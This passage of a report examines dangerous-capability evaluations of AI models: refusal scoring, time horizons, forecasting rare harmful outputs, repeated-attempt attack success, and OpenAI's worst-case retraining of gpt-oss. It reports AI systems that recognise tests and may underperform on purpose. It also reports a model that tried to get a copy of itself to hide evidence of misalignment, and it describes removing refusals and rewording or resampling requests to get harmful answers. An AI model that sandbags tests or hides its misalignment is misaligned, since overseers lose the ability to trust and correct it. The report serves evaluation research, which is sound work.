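Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model refuses 30% of questions and correctly answers 60% of the others, it scores 42% when refusals count as wrong. Dropping the refused questions raises the score to 60%, but those questions may differ from the rest, since a model is more likely to refuse the most dangerous ones. Testing a version that does not refuse avoids having to choose between these scoring methods. SecureBio did this when it tested GPT-5.5's virology knowledge with the biological filter switched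 off.

When a server crashes, evaluators usually repeat or drop the run, because the crash isn't evidence of the model's ability. Kwa and colleagues aimed for eight runs per model on each task, but infrastructure faults left them with slightly fewer in some cases. Dropping these runs is mostly harmless, though long runs are more likely to be lost. If the infrastructure has a 1% chance of failing each hour, 95% of five-hour runs survive but only 67% of 40-hour runs. The remaining sample then contains too many quick runs, which may have been the easier ones. Evaluators also have to check that the model didn't cause the crash.

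Faulty graders can make every model look worse. In the long virology exercise that Scale AI and SecureBio gave to novices, the scoring assumed a section that the instructions had left out. If the graders for 5% of METR's tasks rejected every correct answer, no model could score above 95%. With the slope of 0.6, the measured 50% horizon would fall by about 11% and the 80% horizon by about 28%. Repairing the task and grading the runs again removes the error. Dropping the task takes less work but leaves less data. When METR finds such faults, it repairs the tasks and repeats the affected runs.

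If a model saw the answers during training, its runs look normal, so evaluators cannot detect the problem by reading transcripts. They can compare the model's results with those on new or private tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested the models on a small set of changes to METR's own code that had not leaked into training data. The models did about as well as contractors' working times would predict. METR mostly uses people like those contractors to set its task lengths, so the result gives no sign that memorised answers greatly inflated the horizons, although the set was too small to rule this out.

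### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to handle because a run that shows signs of it may still be valid. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about its test environment. A model that does this might underperform on purpose or refuse more than it would with an ordinary user, either of which would make it look safer than it is. It might also look for the grader, which would inflate its score. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that awareness biases results in a particular direction.

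Excluding the flagged runs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model mentions the test in 40% of its runs and succeeds in 50% of those and 70% of the rest. Awareness may have lowered its success rate, or the artificial tasks may have been easier to recognise and harder to solve. Evaluators could separate these explanations by adding clues about the test to a random selection of runs and comparing the results.

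Even that experiment would measure only the effect of the clues, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so.

A fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed far less of this behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to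 tell whether a model has become more honest or better at hiding its behaviour, so tests before release cannot settle the question.

### The UK institute's cyber time horizons

METR's tasks cover software work in general. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies a similar method to tasks that require a model to find and exploit security weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It mainly reports 80% horizons, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

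In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

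AISI limited each run to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. A run that reaches the limit unfinished counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with a larger budget, so the limit works as another scoring rule. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend but too strict for judging what a well-funded attacker could do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 40 times as many tokens and expected further gains beyond that. METR, by contrast, checks whether the model had enough tokens before accepting the results.

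Even with the token limit, the newest models solved too many tasks for AISI to estimate their horizons precisely. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Estimating a horizon requires tasks at which the model starts to fail. When there are almost none, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 200. The upper ends of the two models' intervals were therefore very high, and without the token limit AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

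### Longer tasks and real work

METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), assessed public models on work relevant to AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about three and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours, but METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime, so the difference does not measure progress between the models.

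The update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times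 as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work.

Part of the gap arises because the figures are based on different people's working time. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's task lengths are based on outsiders like those contractors, while estimates of research work inside a company are presumably based on people who know its systems. An intruder in an unfamiliar network is in much the same position as the contractors, so METR's figures may be more accurate for this kind of misuse than Naam's comparison suggests. They would overstate the time a model saves an attacker who already knows the target, such as a former employee.

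## Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Most of the tests so far concern tasks that a model completes fairly often, but safeguards may fail far less often. A model can refuse nearly every dangerous request and still answer one in a million, and a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss that failure.

Let p be the chance that a query produces a harmful output. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output. The chance rises to 63% for a million queries and 99.995% for 10 million. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

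A small test that produces no harmful outputs proves little about rare failures. If 1,000 queries produce none, the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate p is found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million similar queries would produce about 30,000 harmful outputs. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of queries when none produces a harmful output. A developer would therefore need about three million such queries to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

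### How close each query comes

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to get more information from a small test. A single output shows only whether the model gave a harmful answer that time. But a model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one output shows the behaviour being tested. If the model refuses two queries, one may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. The higher probability is a warning even if the query has not yet produced a harmful answer.

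*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling, but only for narrowly defined outputs of small models. Jones and colleagues later wanted to forecast broader behaviours across many more queries than they had tested.

Their method concentrates on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because these account for much of the risk. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. It serves as a forecast of the highest value among n queries. To extrapolate it, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

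ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score, ψ (psi), rises with p, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values of many different random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

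ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They find the slope a, which is negative, and the constant b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n reaches, and the second formula converts it back:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. About one query in 1,000 reaches the first value and one in 100 reaches the second. Fitting the line to only these two points, rather than all ten, gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

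| Number of queries (n) | Score (ψₙ) | Highest elicitation probability (pₙ) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would have produced a harmful output less than 0.2% of the time. But the forecast is that a million queries would include one that produces a harmful output about once in 15 tries.

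Besides the highest elicitation probability, the same fitted line gives the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries, each sent once, produces the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, if 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, at least one will do so 63% of the time.

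### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which are now old. To study misuse, they chose 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals write 100,000 queries on each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To study misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

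The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
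| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method did better with larger tests, and 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

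The direction of the errors also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditing effort. In the misuse tests, the extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it erred on the safe side more often.

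Most of the misuse results are based on the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model could give away the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled full answers and checked whether a key term appeared. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten for simply reusing the highest value from the test. But this test covered at most 10,000 queries and could not detect elicitation probabilities below about one in 500, so very large errors were impossible.

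Even a perfect forecast of this kind would measure how often information gets past safeguards without showing how much that information helps anyone. Each of the fixed sentences contained a single fact, which an attacker may be able to find elsewhere.

### What the extrapolation assumes

In every experiment, the researchers drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users' queries differ from generated ones and change over time. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small trial release to get a representative sample. This seems sensible for ordinary use but works less well for misuse, because the few people planning an attack may not appear in the sample.

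Pernice and Aranguri make a related criticism in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They point out that the pattern may come more from the spread of prompts in a dataset than from the model's behaviour. They think the forecast answers a different question from theirs, not that it is mistaken. The spread of prompts is part of the risk a developer faces, but the criticism means that a fitted line applies only to one model with one set of prompts, so a developer cannot reuse it for a different group of users.

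The shape of the upper tail also has to stay the same beyond the test. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly show no sign of the trick. Ten million queries would include about 200 such queries, which no method of fitting a line to the test results could have predicted.

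With only ten points, chance also affects the forecast. In the invented example, if the highest elicitation probability had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would have been 42% instead of 6.5%. A line through all ten points would move less than a line through two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which test set is used.

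Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the similar practice of fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales to success rates over repeated attempts. The points come from the same data, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The usual fitting method assumes independent, equally noisy points. A trend that dominates in a small sample may also give way to a slower one later. Part of this criticism also seems to apply to Jones and colleagues, because their ten points are the ranked results of a single test.

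The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes forecasting worst-case risks at "millions of queries". The experiments stopped at 90,000 queries, except for one measure that reached 500,000 by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would require the very large tests it is meant to replace.

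For misuse, the weakest assumption is that users do not adapt. An attacker who gets a refusal will usually change the wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not meant to defeat the safeguards. The changes shifted the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 tries for 11% of requests in their original wording and 61% in their most effective rewording. A forecast based on queries that people send once and never revise may therefore be far too low for a persistent attacker.

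### Later methods

Angell and colleagues also come closest to a replication. They used the risk of some queries to predict the worst case among others, and the predictions matched the results well. But they tested the general idea more than the extrapolation, because they used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, an expansion of little more than twofold. They also split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared on both sides, which would make the prediction easier.

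Their main contribution is using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities themselves with less compute, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly relied on the probability of handwritten sentences. In importance sampling, researchers sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one.

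If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, about 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain the answer. Each counts as 0.001 because the original is 1,000 times less likely to give that answer. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.01%. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they tested small models on single questions, and the method needs access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators usually lack but developers have.

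Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting where compliance is common, and extend the trend to estimate the original model's rate. They report that this takes up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. So far they have tried it on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and they warn that the trend may not hold elsewhere.

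*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if three successive stages each keep the most extreme 10% of cases, and 20% of the last group cross the danger threshold, the overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The paper applies the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but tests only for excessively long or repetitive answers, not misuse. Its prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and it presents the results as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often such answers will occur in use.

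### When an attacker can keep trying

The formula for rare outputs also applies to an attacker who tries repeatedly. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

Repeated sampling can also produce harmful answers from models that usually refuse. Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 harmful requests. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, Qwen to 64%, and Olmo to 18%.

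An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, unless its error rate differed between models.

The 97% figure also depends on every task having the same 30% chance of success. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, it still solves 30% after ten tries. If it has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, it solves about 50% after ten tries. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) explains that putting an average success rate into the formula can overstate the result when the chances differ between tasks.

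Kazdan and colleagues deal with this by estimating how success chances vary across tasks. They use most of their test attempts on the hardest tasks, because after many attempts the overall success rate depends almost entirely on the tasks with very low chances. On mathematics, programming and harmful-request data, their predictions were closer than straight-line fits to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per task. Some of the straight-line fits predicted success rates above 100%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to predict the success rate of attacks over 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. Its average error was 1.66, presumably in percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

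Both approaches describe how often at least one attempt works. An attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt and avoid being stopped before reaching it. The invented figures below show how much these two requirements matter for someone with ten tries and a 30% chance of success on each.

| Attacker's situation | Chance of ending with a success |
|---|---|
| Recognises success and can retry freely | 97% |
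| Recognises success, but each failure carries a 20% risk of being stopped | 68% |
| Accepts the first result that passes a check, which passes 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones | 56% |
| Cannot tell good results from bad and picks one at random | 30% |

With the unreliable check, more tries would barely help, because some result, good or bad, almost always passes within the first ten.

Attacks on software often come close to the first row. An exploit either gives access or it doesn't, and an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software without alerting anyone. The models on AISI's cyber ranges could retry with similar freedom. On a live network, each failure may set off an alarm, which moves the attacker towards the second row. Someone who uses a model through its developer's service also risks losing the account after thousands of suspicious requests.

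Laboratory work is usually closer to the bottom of the table. Attempts are slow and expensive to repeat, and novices, who have trouble spotting wrong advice, may not know why one failed. Attempts are also not independent. Someone who repeats a procedure with the wrong ingredients will fail every time, even if a calculation that assumes independence gives ten failures in a row a low probability.

On the other hand, the formula can understate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure. Kazdan and colleagues assume a fixed chance of success on every attempt, and they exclude methods in which a model uses feedback to repair its code or revise a request. A programming error often comes with a message that helps the model correct it within seconds. A failed experiment gives less information, and more slowly, but a model that is good at troubleshooting could narrow that difference by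 helping a novice work out what to change.

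## Worst-case testing of an open-weight model

Someone who has downloaded a model can retry as often as they like, because its developer cannot see the attempts or close an account. They can also retrain it. Refusals therefore offer little protection, since further training can remove them. The developer of a closed model can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model, but these measures do not affect a copy on someone else's computer. Before releasing a model's weights (its parameters), which it cannot take back, a developer therefore needs to know what a skilled adversary could turn the model into.

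Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it tried to estimate their worst-case risks by retraining the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of other recent open-weight models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which can be very misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but it beat the expert baseline after retraining.

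### The adversary OpenAI imagined

The study assumes an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on the harmful subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary can retrain gpt-oss-120b extensively but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The budget barely explains that limit. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. The assumption therefore rests mostly on the adversary lacking the expertise to build such a model.

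OpenAI simulated this adversary with the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general ability. OpenAI then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, and released neither version.

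### The biology and cyber results

The main biology tests were four sets of text questions. OpenAI compared the retrained model with human experts and with a non-refusing version of o3, its leading model.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above |
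| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

These results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. In the model card's results for the release version, o3 also scored highest on tacit knowledge. SecureBio ran four more tests, including the text questions from its Virology Capabilities Test. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528.

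OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss with two newer open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained model was generally the best of the four, but its lead over all the others was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench. Without retraining or a browser, gpt-oss had at least one open-weight rival with a similar or better score on most tests.

Retraining barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as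 managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far retrying would take an attacker. They adjusted the usual formula for repeated attempts to allow for attempts that tend to fail together:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α (alpha) is below 1 when attempts are correlated. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would give the same chance of success as ten independent ones. They estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

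### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests inside the company, concluded that the retrained model did not reach High, the capability threshold at issue. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also gave reasons for wanting to release the model. Developers can adapt it to their own needs, and running it privately and cheaply may be especially useful in global health. The argument for release can be set out as four premises:

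1. OpenAI's retraining got about as much out of the model as a real adversary could.
2. The retrained model was still below High, since it was generally no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High.
3. Other open-weight models already offered nearly the same capability, so the release would add little risk.
4. Better tools and techniques would not overturn these findings later.

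OpenAI argued for the first three. It did not argue for the last one directly, but an irreversible release depends on it.

### Could a real adversary have done better?

Few criminals or terrorists could match OpenAI's training system, and some of the biology data OpenAI used came from specialists whom a novice could not easily recruit. OpenAI probably tried hard enough to represent the adversary it described. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Their supporting software was also simple. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and they did not test the effect of putting it back.

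OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert, to review an early draft. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. Among others, OpenAI rejected an urgent recommendation to let the model generate several attempts and pick the best on every test. It had tried this on some tests and expected little benefit from doing so on the rest.

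METR (2025) says that OpenAI limited the review to changes possible within 14 business days, and that METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

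METR also points out that OpenAI left better-resourced actors out of scope. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. This seems the biggest gap in the premise, because an attacker doesn't need millions of dollars or machine learning skills if someone else has already done the work. People had already published "uncensored" versions of earlier open-weight models. The worst case should therefore reflect the best retrained version that anyone is likely to share.

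### A threshold outsiders cannot check

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had set them. It said the decision was holistic and also considered threat models and safeguards. Holistic judgement is reasonable when every test is imperfect, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how close o3 or gpt-oss came to High.

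They may have been close, since METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI kept it as a unique signal and added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. The retrained model fell short on both tests, which makes the finding more convincing than a result from ProtocolQA alone.

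The choice of baseline still matters a lot. The 80% baseline for tacit knowledge is how often the experts' most common answer was correct. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the model card scored higher than that. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of only 12 experts, which depends mostly on the third-best person's score. The test has 52 questions, so a model that scores 30% has a standard error of about six points, roughly the size of its shortfall from the expert baseline.

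Active Site's wet-lab trial gives the premise limited independent support. It found no significant benefit from models of o3's generation, but it was too small to rule one out.

### When rivals set the baseline

OpenAI tested the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with existing open-weight models. At first, the main comparison was with DeepSeek R1-0528, which gpt-oss outperformed. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI then found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have added more risk if OpenAI had released it a few months earlier.

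The comparison may also understate what rival models could do, since OpenAI did not retrain them. This makes its finding of a small marginal risk more cautious, provided that the rivals respond to retraining about as well as gpt-oss does. Scores for the untouched models would not show whether gpt-oss is unusually easy to retrain. Equal scores for gpt-oss and o3 also do not mean that the two are equally useful to an attacker, because misusing o3 through OpenAI's service risks detection, while running gpt-oss privately does not.

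Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could take open-weight models to High or beyond without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed threshold prevents this drift because a model above it fails no matter how many rival models are also above it. This protection depends on the quality of the threshold, so METR's complaint matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

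### How the gap looked in 2026

Later tools could still make gpt-oss more capable, as better scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo. But Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and its cyber scores did not improve. Since most of its cyber failures came from general weaknesses, an attacker would probably gain more by switching to a newer model than by improving gpt-oss.

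AISI tested the newer open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on its cyber ranges. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparison with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
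| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro on whole attacks. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the frontier model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open-weight model can. When frontier capability jumps, as it did with Mythos Preview, the same lag means a larger difference in capability.

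AISI did not retrain the models or tune its software to them, and says it probably slightly underestimated them. AISI had little trouble with refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few tasks, but a few retries got around this. Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if they did not all get stuck at the same step.

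AISI's figures put the gap between open-weight and closed models at a few months, which still gives defenders time to fix flaws with the better closed models. This suggests that it was premature for some commentators to conclude that the gap had disappeared. Uren (2026), for example, argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting closed models could no longer keep such capabilities from malicious users.

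In May 2025, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known software flaws and leave defenders less time to respond. It expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would give those groups a far more capable model to adapt. It would fail an absolute test like OpenAI's, because OpenAI rates Astra above High. It might still pass a marginal test if a rival had released a similar model first.

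*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. That record probably understates the use of open-weight models, because developers of closed models can watch for misuse and report it, while nobody monitors private copies of open-weight models.

### Profiling the adversary in advance

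Unlike many developers, OpenAI described its adversary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that many say very little about who might misuse their models. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others write only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several describe nobody. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no such descriptions.

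Zhang proposes that developers profile each adversary on six attributes before designing tests. The right-hand column below gives this profile for the adversary in the gpt-oss study.

| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Adversary in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts; makes breakthroughs in AI | Can retrain models (fourth of five tiers) |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Can collect relevant data; otherwise not stated |
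| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster; institution of 100 or more | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Strong training infrastructure; laboratory access not stated |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Millions of dollars for computing (fourth of five tiers) |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | Not stated |

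The missing information affects how to interpret the results. Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 better reflect the time and money an adversary has. Readers need the same information to judge whether 367 attempts at a puzzle are realistic. Shared profiles would also make marginal-risk claims easier to compare, because two developers may now both report a small increase in risk while assuming quite different attackers.

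The scheme allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, so developers would have to choose a few, and they could choose ones that their model is likely to pass. Each profile also describes only one actor. In the gpt-oss study, the adversary who retrains the model is an expert with millions of dollars, but the biology threshold concerns what a novice could do with the retrained model. These may be different people who never meet, as in METR's example of the start-up. For an open-weight release, developers probably need one profile for whoever might retrain the model and another for whoever might download the result.

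## An espionage campaign run with Claude in 2025

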